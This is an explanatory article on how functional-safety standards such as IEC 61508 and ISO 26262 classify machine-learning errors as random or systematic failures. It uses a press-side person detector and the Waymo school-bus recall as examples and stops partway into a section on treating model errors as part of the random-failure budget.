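# Machine-learning errors and the split between random and systematic failures in functional safety

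## Random hardware failures, systematic failures and safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Examples of such systems are a burner control that shuts off the gas when the flame goes out and an interlock that stops a press when someone opens its gate. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, including computer-based ones. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition between 1998 and 2000 and the second, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, in 2010. Several industries have their own versions, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles, IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 62061 for machinery.

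IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, such as those caused by wear, from systematic failures, such as those caused by design mistakes. Engineers calculate a rate for random hardware failures and compare it with a target. For systematic failures they calculate no rate and rely instead on prescribed development, review and test activities. Neither treatment easily fits the errors of machine-learning models. These errors come from the design, as programming mistakes do, but they occur on real inputs at a rate that testers can measure. Some engineers class them as ordinary design faults, some would add them to the hardware failure rate, and some want a third category. Others class them as design faults but hold that a design fault can also have a probability.

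### A person detector and three ways it can fail

For example, a camera mounted above a hydraulic press in a factory might send twenty images a second to a small computer, which decides whether anyone is standing in a marked zone around the press. If someone is, the computer opens a relay to stop the press. The safety function is to stop the press whenever a person enters the zone. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the press running with a person inside the zone. Stopping the press when nobody is there is a nuisance, but IEC 61508 counts it as a safe failure.

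After six years of heat and vibration, a cell in one of the computer's memory chips stops holding its charge. The computer keeps reading an old image of an empty floor, so the press does not stop when a worker walks up to it. The detector had worked the day before, and it works again after a technician replaces the board.

Now suppose the board works, but a programmer made a mistake in the routine that matches image columns to positions on the floor, so the routine ignores a narrow strip at the edge of the picture. Anyone who approaches along that strip goes undetected. Every unit the firm has sold has had this fault since its first day, and replacing the board doesn't fix it because the new one runs the same program.

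In the last case, the board is sound and the program runs as intended. A machine-learning model, trained on a large collection of photographs, decides "person" or "no person". Most people in the photographs were standing, and when a worker crouches beside a pallet to pick up a bolt, the model outputs "no person". This is a machine-learning error, meaning a wrong output from a trained model that is running as built on working hardware.

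### Random and systematic failure in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from one or more of the degradation mechanisms in the hardware. A failed memory cell is a typical example. Heat, vibration and age cause such failures. No one can predict when a particular cell will fail, but across many chips the failures occur at a fairly steady rate.

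ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions that engineers usually cite as TR 5469, reproduces the 2010 standard's quite different definition of a systematic failure: a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be eliminated only by modifying the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or some other relevant factor. The programmer's slip fits this definition because it has an identifiable cause, recurs whenever the same situation arises, and remains after any repair that doesn't change the design. A wrongly chosen resistor, a misprint in a maintenance manual or a forgotten requirement can also cause systematic failures.

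Engineers separate random from systematic failures because they can estimate the rate of random failures by watching many units. Suppose a supplier runs 10,000 memory chips for 10,000 hours each and five fail. That is five failures in 100 million chip-hours, or an estimated rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Each chip is a separate trial, because each has its own small flaws and its own history. The estimate therefore also applies to the next batch of the same type under similar conditions. Engineers can also add the rates of different parts. If the camera has a dangerous failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the computer 3 × 10⁻⁷ and the relay 1 × 10⁻⁷, and any one of them can disable the detector, the whole chain has a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

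Watching ten thousand copies of the same program process the same images yields no more information than watching one, because every copy has the same faulty routine and fails on the same images. Adding a second chip of the same type protects against wear-out, since the two will seldom wear out in the same hour, but adding a second copy of the program gives no such protection against the faulty routine, since both copies miss the same worker at the same moment.

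When safety functions consisted only of hardware, engineers focused on random hardware failures. According to ISO/IEC, they turned their attention to systematic failures that arise during design and development as software took over more of these functions.

### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades the dependability of a safety function in four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. Each level has a numerical target for dangerous failures, and the unit depends on how often the function faces a demand, meaning an occasion on which it has to act or decide. For functions that face a demand at most about once a year, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical reactor, the target is the average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD). For functions that face demands more often or work continuously, it is the average frequency of dangerous failure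 per hour (PFH). Workers step up to a press many times a shift, so the person detector needs a PFH target.

| SIL | PFD (at most about one demand a year) | PFH (frequent demand or continuous operation) | Average running time per dangerous failure at the upper PFH limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour | about 11 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour | about 114 years |
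| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour | about 1,140 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour | about 11,400 years |

The last column is calculated by division, using 8,760 hours per year, and describes a single unit that runs continuously, which can make the targets look excessive. If a manufacturer has 1,000 presses in the field, each running 5,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for five million hours a year, and the upper limit of SIL 2 permits five dangerous failures in that time.

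A risk assessment determines the level for each safety function. If a reactor would burst about once in 20 years without protection, and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years, the safety function has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500. This corresponds to a PFD of 2 × 10⁻³, which falls in SIL 2. The standard provides this method and some example techniques, but it does not prescribe a level for any particular machine.

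The table stops at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour because IEC sets these as the lowest targets that anyone may claim for a single safety-related system. IEC explains in a note that they represent what relatively complex systems could achieve at the time, though simple designs may achieve lower values.

For hardware, the step from a component's failure rate to the target is short. Suppose a shutdown system can fail silently at a rate of λ per hour, and technicians test it every T hours. At a time t after the last test, the chance that it has already failed is about λt. Averaged over the whole interval, that gives

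PFD ≈ λT / 2.

With λ at 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours), the PFD is about 4.4 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band. Halving the test interval halves the PFD. In a single-channel system that works continuously, like the detector, the PFH is roughly the sum of the dangerous failure rates that the built-in self-tests do not catch. With the invented figures above and no self-tests, the detector's hardware has a PFH of 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is also in the SIL 2 band.

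### Why software has a systematic capability and no failure rate

This arithmetic does not account for the programmer's mistake. How often the faulty strip causes harm depends on where people walk. The fault never matters in a factory where the strip faces a wall, but it matters every shift if the strip faces the canteen door. A failure rate measured at either site therefore describes the program together with the site's operational profile, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs reach the system in use. A firm that discovers the fault will also correct it, and the measured rate then applies only to the old version.

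IEC 61508 therefore handles systematic failures through requirements for avoiding and controlling design faults, which are based on experience and judgement from industrial practice. The 2010 edition states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". In the same sentence, though, IEC allows a developer that has met all the requirements of the standard to claim that a safety function meets its target failure measure. The maker of the person detector can thus claim SIL 2, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, having counted only the failures of the camera, the computer and the relay. For the software, the claim rests on how the developers worked.

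Systematic capability, rated from SC 1 to SC 4 to match the four SILs, is a measure of confidence that an element's protection against systematic failures is good enough for the level in question. Part 3 of the standard, which covers software, has tables that mark which techniques are recommended or highly recommended at each level. For test coverage, it may be enough at the lower levels that the tests run every statement in the program. At SIL 4, the standard highly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

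An SC grade is a judgement about the development process. SC 3 software is developed under a stricter process than SC 2 software, and most engineers expect it to contain fewer faults, but the grade does not measure how many fewer or how often those faults will cause failures.

A SIL claim for a complete function requires hardware that meets both the numerical target and the standard's minimum redundancy, and sufficient systematic capability in every element. The weaker of the two, hardware or systematic capability, limits the SIL. If the detector's hardware reached 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, good enough for SIL 3, but its software had only SC 2, the function would rank as SIL 2, and better hardware would not raise it. With SC 3 software on hardware at 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the function would also rank as SIL 2.

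The expression "SIL 2 software" is common but loose, because a SIL belongs to the complete safety function, from sensor to actuator. According to a note in the draft third edition, the standard can be applied to part of a safety function, but this yields no final SIL statement for that part. The changes listed for the new edition include a clearer distinction between the required SIL and the achieved systematic capability, so the confusion was evidently common enough for the committee to address.

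### How developers train a model and freeze it

The case of the crouching worker is harder to classify, and the difficulty starts with how the detector was developed. A conventional programmer writes rules, but developers of a machine-learning model begin with a formula that contains many adjustable numbers, often millions, called weights. They gather photographs and mark where people appear in them. A training program runs a photograph through the formula, compares the output with the marks, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times over all the training photographs. The developers then measure the error on photographs they held back from training.

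If the developers are satisfied with the result, they freeze the model. They store the weights in a fixed file, install that file in every unit, and don't change it until the next release. Some systems keep learning in use, which is awkward for a safety function. ISO/IEC warns that continued learning undermines verification and validation, because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers examined. Everything below concerns frozen models.

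A frozen model is deterministic, apart from small numerical differences between processors, so every unit that receives the image of the crouching worker will miss him. Replacing the board does not correct the error, which requires a change to the product. In these respects, the error matches a systematic failure.

A model's failure to detect a crouching worker fits the definition of a systematic failure less well where the definition requires a "certain cause". There is no faulty line of code. The most likely cause is the set of training photographs, and the ISO/IEC report states that a model is incorrect if its training data leave out important cases. The report adds that more examples of familiar situations can make the problem worse by steering the model away from rare situations that do occur. Developers can add pictures of crouching people and retrain the model, but retraining changes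 all the weights at once. The new model may detect this worker and miss someone the old one would have detected.

The process requirements of IEC 61508 are also harder to apply to machine learning, because their techniques assume a specification against which reviewers can compare the program. "Find every person" is barely a specification, since nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are a person. ISO/IEC describes functions of this type as driven less by specification and more by observation of data. Test coverage is also less informative. Most detector models have hardly any branches, so a single photograph exercises nearly all the code, and full coverage gives the tester almost no information about whether the model detects crouching workers.

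On the factory floor, the model's misses behave much like failures of worn-out chips. Light, clothing, posture and background vary between images, and the misses follow no pattern that an observer could use to predict the next one. Over a hundred thousand images from the same place, the fraction of misses may settle to a steady value, from which an engineer could calculate a failure rate. If the model misses one person in 10,000 who enter the zone, and workers enter ten times an hour, it misses one person per thousand hours on average. That is a frequency of 10⁻³ per hour, a hundred times the upper limit of SIL 1 and far above the hardware's contribution. Whether this calculation is legitimate, and whether its result can be set beside the hardware figure of 6 × 10⁻⁷, depends on how one classifies the error.

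### What the standards provide for AI

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, contains almost nothing on AI. Engineers sometimes cite it as a ban on AI because of one line in a Part 3 table that grades techniques for software architecture. The line covers artificial intelligence for fault correction, meaning the use of AI to recover from faults while the system is running. The table marks this "not recommended" at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. "Not recommended" is weaker than a prohibition, since a developer can still use the technique after giving reasons and agreeing them with the assessor. The line does not apply to a model that looks for people in images, because such a model does not correct faults. The obstacle for the person detector is the rest of Part 3, with its requirements for specifications and coverage tests.

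According to an ISO/IEC report, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some expressly forbid it. The report names one exception, ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard about hazards that arise even when nothing has broken.

TR 5469, which appeared in January 2024, was the first attempt by the international standards bodies to close this gap. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard a machine under AI control, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The person detector belongs to the first group. Being a technical report, it gives guidance and contains no requirements that a product could meet or fail. Its best-known contribution is a sorting of AI technology into three classes, according to how far existing methods can carry a safety argument:

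- Class I is technology that developers can build and review with the existing functional safety standards.
- Class II is technology for which those standards are not enough, but for which developers can identify further methods, such as additional verification and validation, that together achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III is technology for which no such set of methods is known.

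A small model with a transparent structure, in a field where engineers understand the physics, may qualify for class I. The person detector could reach class II at best, and its makers would have to argue for it. The report suggests that they do so in three stages (acquiring the data, deriving the model from the data, and running the model), choosing for each stage the properties that matter and the criteria for accepting them. It combines the classes with usage levels, which depend on how much influence the AI has on the safety function. A model whose output decides whether the press stops has about as much influence as possible.

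The classes sort technologies by the methods available for them and do not specify whether the remaining errors are random or systematic. However, the report leans toward treating them as systematic. For safety functions that include AI, it calls for additional assurance that the systematic capability is sufficient for the environment of use, and it proposes extending the catalogue of measures against systematic failures.

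The draft third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the three classes as "software technology classes". IEC circulated the draft in February 2025, and the first vote on it closed that May. According to *Functional safety*, the British standards body BSI's page for the draft of Part 1, the scope includes class I software without further conditions and class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It has no such provision for class III software. A note adds that a safety integrity level can apply to the hardware that runs software of any of the three classes. A manufacturer could therefore still calculate the wear-out rate of the memory chip in the usual way, whatever model the computer runs.

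IEC's draft of Part 4, *Functional safety* (2025), adds definitions of the classes and keeps the 2010 statement that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. So the committee was accommodating AI without changing, in that draft, the principle that software has no failure rate.

These provisions come from drafts that IEC marked as subject to change and unfit for reference. The vote on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, and in mid-November IEC's *Functional safety* entry for Part 1 (2026) still listed the edition as in development. The entry's summary of the final text confirms that the scope contains a clarification on artificial intelligence by software technology class. It does not repeat the conditions for classes I and II, so it does not confirm that the 2025 wording was kept. IEC's *Functional safety* entry on software (2026) lists the changes to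 Part 3 and has no item on AI. It does mention guidance on "data driven systems", which in IEC 61508 means software that engineers configure through application data, not software that learns from data. *Standards Development*, a page by the 61508 Association, a cross-industry group in Britain, puts publication in early 2027.

TS 22440 is further behind. It is planned in three parts, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples of application in Part 3. *Artificial intelligence*, the project notice from the German standards institute DIN, describes Part 1 as a document for use with the applicable functional safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508 for a manufacturer of detectors. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If the class II condition remains in the final text of IEC 61508,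 manufacturers will need TS 22440 before they can claim conformity for a person detector with a trained model, and the two documents may well not be published at the same time.

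## The view that machine-learning errors are systematic faults

The simplest way to classify machine-learning errors in functional safety is to treat them as systematic faults, like programming mistakes. On this view, the missed crouching worker results from a design fault, just as a miss in the faulty strip at the edge of the picture does, even though nobody typed a wrong line of code. Like other software, the model then adds nothing to the SIL calculation, and its developer must provide process rigor, meaning the prescribed activities that take the place of a measured failure rate.

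### The argument from the definition

People who hold this view argue that a frozen model's errors fit both parts of the definition of systematic failure, because they follow deterministically from a cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the operating procedures or something similar.

The model is a fixed calculation. The computer receives an image as a grid of numbers, combines them with the weights in a set order to produce a score, and compares the score with a threshold. If the image of the crouching worker scores 0.12 against a threshold of 0.5, the same image will score 0.12 tomorrow, and also on a unit in another factory. The misses look scattered because the images vary. When a worker bends a little further or a cloud passes over the skylight, the computer receives different numbers. Nobody calls the programmer's mistake random, although it too causes a miss only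 when someone happens to walk along the strip.

The cause lies in the data, the objective or the architecture. The training photographs may include too few crouching people. The objective, the quantity that training minimizes, may penalize a missed person and a false alarm equally, although one can kill and the other only stops the press. The architecture may shrink the image so far that a crouching figure covers a handful of pixels. Developers may not know which of these caused the error until they change one and retrain, but they also don't know the cause of an ordinary bug until they find it. The definition requires that a cause exist, not that anyone has identified it.

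Chance does play a part in training. Developers usually start from random weights and shuffle the photographs. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that training twice on the same data may produce two different models. Whether the product misses this worker may therefore depend on the random seed used in training. A defender of the view can reply that this chance was over before the first unit left the factory. A tired programmer's slip is also partly bad luck, but once the firm ships the program, the slip is a property of the design.

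Every unit shares the blind spot, and replacing the board does not remove it. The firm has to retrain or redesign the network, or change something around the model, such as by installing a fence that people can only pass through upright.

Salay and colleagues reached much the same position for the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, though they do not use the term "systematic failure". Some faults in machine-learning systems are ordinary ones. A neuron that randomly changes its connections in a running network, for example, is a fault in the underlying platform. Faults in the network's topology, learning algorithm or training set are specific to machine learning, but they all lead to one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input, as do most software faults. Salay and colleagues concluded that the existing recommendations on failure analysis apply.

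The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. A worn relay also gives an incorrect output for some input, so the form of a failure does not show whether it is random or systematic. The classification has to depend on where the faults are, and a training set is part of development.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), a longer study, adds a comparison with ordinary programs, which also have bugs and so, in a sense, an error rate. ISO 26262 requires enough rigor in development to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but it does not require anyone to measure the error rate.

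In TR 5469 and the draft third edition of IEC 61508, the international committees also lean toward treating machine-learning errors as systematic faults, but their support has to be inferred because neither document definitively classifies these errors.

### Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

In late 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis developed a fault that fits this account well, though what happened after the repair fits it less well. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs the taxis in several American cities. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then drove round it while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an evaluation on 17 October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around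 a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA investigators noted that the fleet drove about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo gave its explanation in December in a mandatory filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software had for some time included a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, without causing this behaviour. Then a release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting at a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

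This account fits nearly every element of the definition. Waymo traced the behaviour to an interaction between two parts of the design. It put the number of affected vehicles at 3,067 and said that all of them had the defect. The fault was not caused by wear, and Waymo corrected it with a software update rolled out between 5 and 17 November. A fault that is always present can still cause failures in only a small fraction of encounters. Waymo's chief safety officer said that the cars met thousands of school buses every week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*), while Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault from 25 September to 14 November.

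Waymo does not say in the form whether the changed prediction method is a trained model. Even if it is, the fault arose from the interaction between its output and a separate rule about priority vehicles, so the case resembles a conventional software integration error at least as much as a blind spot in a neural network.

The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, kept its own count of illegal passes by Waymo cars. Its lawyers' letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports 19 since the school year began, about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that the software updates were in place. That alone proves little, because some cars were still waiting for the update until 17 November.

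By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, and Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) dated the latest four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. These four are harder to explain away because they came after the update had reached every car. In early December the district had also lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test session, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The five passes in the seven and a half weeks after the letter average about 0.7 a week, less than half the earlier rate, which would agree with Waymo's claim of a material improvement. But those weeks included Thanksgiving and the Christmas holidays, so part of the drop may only reflect fewer buses on the road.

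*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the 12 January incident in detail. The car stopped for the bus, then sent a remote human assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The board had not determined the probable cause, but on these facts the fault in the recall may not have been involved. A remote assistant's wrong answer isn't a machine-learning error, and if it fits the definition of systematic failure at all, it fits under operating procedures.

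Other incidents may come from faults that existed before August. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine passes since May 2025. If any happened before the August release, the interaction Waymo described cannot have caused them.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had worked. According to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date on which Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents or whether the repair worked.

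Classifying the error as systematic correctly predicted the kind of remedy, since only a change of software or procedure could have helped. It did not indicate how many other faults could produce the same behaviour, or therefore how much safer the fleet would be once Waymo had removed one of them. NHTSA seems to have wanted both kinds of information. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter of 3 December 2025, it asked Waymo for the causes and the software version at each incident, and also for the number of times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus.

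An Austin police official compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, telling Fox 7 Austin that about 98 percent of people ticketed for passing a school bus in the first semester did not get a second ticket. Drivers learn from a ticket, but Waymo's cars share a fault that remains in all of them until the company releases new software. The comparison is a little unfair because a whole fleet meets far more buses than any one driver.

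### Whether the same input gives the same output

The argument so far assumes that a frozen model is deterministic. Peter Bernard Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, questioned this on an engineers' mailing list. Another member, Bruce Hunter, had written that it was too early to dismiss machine-learning failures as just systematic, but that they resembled systematic failures because they were deterministically related to a cause, namely the learning process, the environment and the data. In *Failure Modes in ML*, Ladkin (2019) asked Hunter whether he was so sure. He wrote that the computer calculates floating-point numbers by the trillion, and he doubted that anyone could determine the effect of the rounding errors.

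This doubt can mean that nobody can predict the effect of rounding, or that the effect may differ from one run to the next. If the effect is only unpredictable, the view still holds, because even without rounding nobody can predict the output of a large network without running it. Differences between runs are a more serious problem for the view, and they do occur. The following table compares them with other sources of variation.

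| Source of variation | Does repeating the input repeat the output? | What removes the error for good | Class under IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model, fixed computer and program) | Yes | Retraining or redesign | Systematic |
| Rounding that depends on the order of calculation | Usually, except close to the threshold | Retraining, redesign or a fixed order of calculation | Systematic |
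| Deliberate sampling | Not necessarily | Retraining, or a different rule for choosing the output | Systematic, though with a probability for each input |
| Learning in service | Not after the weights have changed | A change to the learning rule or its data | Systematic, but peculiar to one unit |
| A bit flip or a worn circuit in the chip | Not once the hardware has failed | Reloading the weights or replacing the chip | Random hardware failure |

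Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while starting with 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of small units, and a different split can change the last digits of the model's score.

A difference of this size matters only for a score very close to the threshold. Suppose rounding can change the detector's score by one millionth, and the scores of people in the zone are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rounding could then decide the outcome for about two people in a million. The miss rate assumed for the detector, one person in 10,000, is 50 times as high. Nearly all the misses would be of people like the crouching worker, whose score of 0.12 is too far below 0.5 for rounding to matter. If the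 detector runs on a small computer that processes one image at a time, the developers can also check for differences directly by running 100,000 recorded images twice and comparing the two sets of scores.

The effect can be much larger in language models. These models produce text one word or part of a word at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each choice. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable continuation, so the same prompt should always yield the same text. Users of models on shared servers still get different texts from identical prompts. One important cause is that the server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. The software divides the sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the last digit of a result. If two continuations are almost equally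 probable, that change can affect which one the program picks, and the texts then drift apart because every later word depends on the earlier ones.

This looks random to a user, but it has nothing to do with wear. Engineers can change the design of the arithmetic routines so that the result no longer depends on batch size, though this usually makes them slower. Conventional software has comparable faults, in which two parts of a program race each other and the result depends on which finishes first. These faults are hard to reproduce, but engineers still treat them as design faults. Under the definition, a systematic failure is related deterministically to its cause, and that cause may include timing and load as well as the tester's input.

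Above temperature zero, a language model picks each next word at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. Its designers intend this variation, which means the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one later. This is a stronger objection to calling the model deterministic than rounding is. Defenders of the view can reply that the draw comes from a pseudo-random generator whose starting number is simply another input, and that the model repeats itself exactly when given the same starting number. This reply fails if the number comes from a physical source of randomness, but the error is still not a random hardware failure, because no component has degraded.

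Sampling changes what a designer can do about the error. If the model answers a question wrongly in 2 percent of draws, asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of a wrong result to about 0.1 percent. If it answers wrongly in 70 percent of draws, the majority is wrong about 78 percent of the time. Repetition reduces errors that come from chance in sampling, but it makes errors more likely where the model has learned the wrong answer. Unlike an ordinary systematic failure, a sampled error has a true probability even for one fixed input, but the remedy still lies in the design.

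**Learning in service.** Hunter added that a system that keeps learning in use would acquire more systematic faults. After six months, a detector in a bakery, where everyone wears white, would have different weights from a detector of the same type in a foundry, so copies would no longer share every blind spot. Reloading the original weights would remove a newly learned error, much like a repair, but the detector would learn it again in the same bakery unless someone changed the learning rule. The error would therefore still be systematic.

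Ladkin recalled that about ten years earlier NASA had seen some hope of analysing static networks with Liapunov functions, a mathematical tool for proving that a system stays stable, but none for networks that keep adapting. The adapting networks had worked best in practice, for example in experiments on controlling an aircraft with its engines.

A particle from cosmic radiation or an ageing memory cell can flip a bit in the memory of an accelerator, the chip that runs the model. The effect depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes it by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is too little to notice. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the model's output is likely to be nonsense. The model's design is not at fault. Reloading the file restores the model, other units continue to work, and engineers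 can estimate how often bits flip by testing many chips. These failures therefore belong in the hardware calculation. The usual protections are memory that corrects single-bit errors and periodic checks of the stored weights against a checksum.

A machine-learning error is defined as a wrong output on working hardware, so an output corrupted by a flipped bit is not one, even if it looks the same from outside. Repeatability doesn't reliably show that a failure is systematic. A worn multiplier in the accelerator may give the same wrong product every time it receives the same two numbers, but this is still a random hardware failure. The failure would be systematic if a mistake in the chip's layout caused the wrong product. Of the sources of variation in the table, only failing hardware makes an error non-systematic.

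### What process rigor requires for a trained model

ISO 26262 sets rigor by automotive safety integrity level, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. For software, the level determines which methods the standard recommends or highly recommends. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in Part 6, which covers software. Some, such as coding guidelines, prevent faults. Verification and testing find faults so that developers can repair them. Fault-tolerance methods keep remaining faults from causing failures.

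Much of this stops working when the component is a trained model. Salay and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the 34 techniques the standard sets out for individual software units do not apply to machine learning. One is the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, since a network has no variable names. Other techniques carry over unchanged, mainly those that use only inputs and outputs, such as tests with extreme values. Fault injection also carries over, because testers can break links in a network or change its weights at random and observe the effect. A third group needs adapting. For example, in a walkthrough a programmer leads colleagues through the code line by line, but a network has no readable equivalent.

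Salay and Czarnecki measured the loss by cause. They calculated a score S for each integrity level a, as the share of the recommended methods that still apply:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over the methods m of one type, either verification or testing. C is 1 if the method still applies and 0 if it doesn't, and R is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. For example, if there are two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, and the only one that still applies is highly recommended, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. The results below are averaged over the four levels.

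| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but no interpretable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A specification is thus important for both verification and testing, which Salay and Czarnecki call the "heart and soul" of safety assurance. An interpretable model matters mostly for verification, which includes reviews and inspections. The person detector has neither a full specification nor an interpretable model, so methods that need either are unavailable. The detector's scores therefore cannot exceed the lower value in each column, 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

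Reviews and coverage tests therefore need substitutes. Salay and colleagues suggest that standards state the intent of a technique, such as clarity for human readers, and leave the means open. For functions such as recognizing a pedestrian, they would require partial specifications instead of a complete one. For instance, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall lets developers filter out some false detections. They would also require a specification of the training set and a measure of how well the photographs cover that specification. Salay and Czarnecki also work through Part 6, proposing a decision gate at which developers justify the use of machine learning and separate requirements for data collection, model selection, training and model verification. In an annex to TR 5469, ISO/IEC similarly considers how the techniques in Part 3 of IEC 61508 apply to AI.

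For the person detector, a data specification might list six postures, five kinds of lighting, four distances and three backgrounds, which makes 360 combinations. If it requires at least 20 photographs of each, the developers need at least 7,200. A reviewer can check the photographs against the specification as objectively as they would check a coverage report for code, and will notice if none show crouching people under evening light. But the check covers only the listed conditions, so if nobody thought of a worker half hidden behind a pallet, coverage can reach 100 percent without a photograph of one.

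Failure mode and effects analysis, a method from hardware engineering, is another way to organize the work. Engineers list how each part can fail, what would follow and how they would notice. For a trained model they can apply it to the steps of development, since that is where the faults enter. Some illustrative rows for the detector would be:

| Step | What can go wrong | Effect at the press | Check |
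|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting photographs | Few pictures of crouching people | The detector misses crouching workers | Count the pictures for each posture and lighting |
| Marking people in them | Markers skip people half hidden by pallets | The model learns to ignore half-hidden people | A second person marks a sample, and reviewers compare |
| Training | The objective treats misses and false alarms alike | The detector misses people in doubtful images | Penalize misses more heavily and report them separately |
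| Installing | Conversion to a more compact number format shifts the scores | People with scores near the threshold disappear | Repeat the tests on the installed computer |

Such a table draws attention to causes that a code review would never find. It does not show how often any of them will cause a miss, and the checks in the last column are of no use until someone carries them out.

### Whether rigor lowers the error rate

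The principle behind ISO 26262 is that more rigor leaves less risk, but there is little direct evidence of this for trained models. The percentages in the Salay analyses are shares of methods that remain usable, not error rates. A direct test would have several teams develop the same detector at different grades of rigor, then count each detector's misses on photographs that no team had seen. No such trial appears to exist for machine learning, and no one has shown that a model developed to the requirements for one level makes fewer dangerous errors than one developed to those for the level below.

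Some of the activities clearly help. Developers who add photographs of situations their model handles badly usually see fewer misses in those situations, and correcting wrong labels in the training data tends to help as well. But these improvements don't show that the activities together achieve the intended integrity level. Developers can easily measure a model's error rate, so the lack of comparisons between activities and error rates is more awkward here than for conventional software, whose failures are often too rare to count.

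Salay and colleagues themselves doubt that rigorous development is sufficient at high integrity levels, because better or larger training sets are unlikely ever to reduce the error rate enough. They would therefore require fault tolerance. One option is to add a second recognizer with a different model and different training data, so that disagreement between the two signals a possible error. Another is to restrict the model's choices to a "safety envelope" of behaviours known to be safe. They also advise against using machine learning for a complete system from camera to steering, because such a system has no stable parts that engineers could check or protect separately.

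## The view that machine-learning errors belong in the random-failure budget

A rigorous development process does not give the maker of the person detector a figure for how often the detector will miss someone. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose to calculate that figure and count it against the failure rate that the safety integrity level permits. The model's errors would then use up part of the allowance that engineers otherwise keep for hardware failures, such as worn relays and failing memory chips. Braband works for Siemens Mobility, which makes trains and railway signalling, and Schäbe for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland.

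### Training as statistical estimation

A risk analysis treats a control system as a black box, so Braband and Schäbe infer that a function containing a trained model gets its SIL in the same way as any other function. Only the rules for showing that the function reaches that level may differ.

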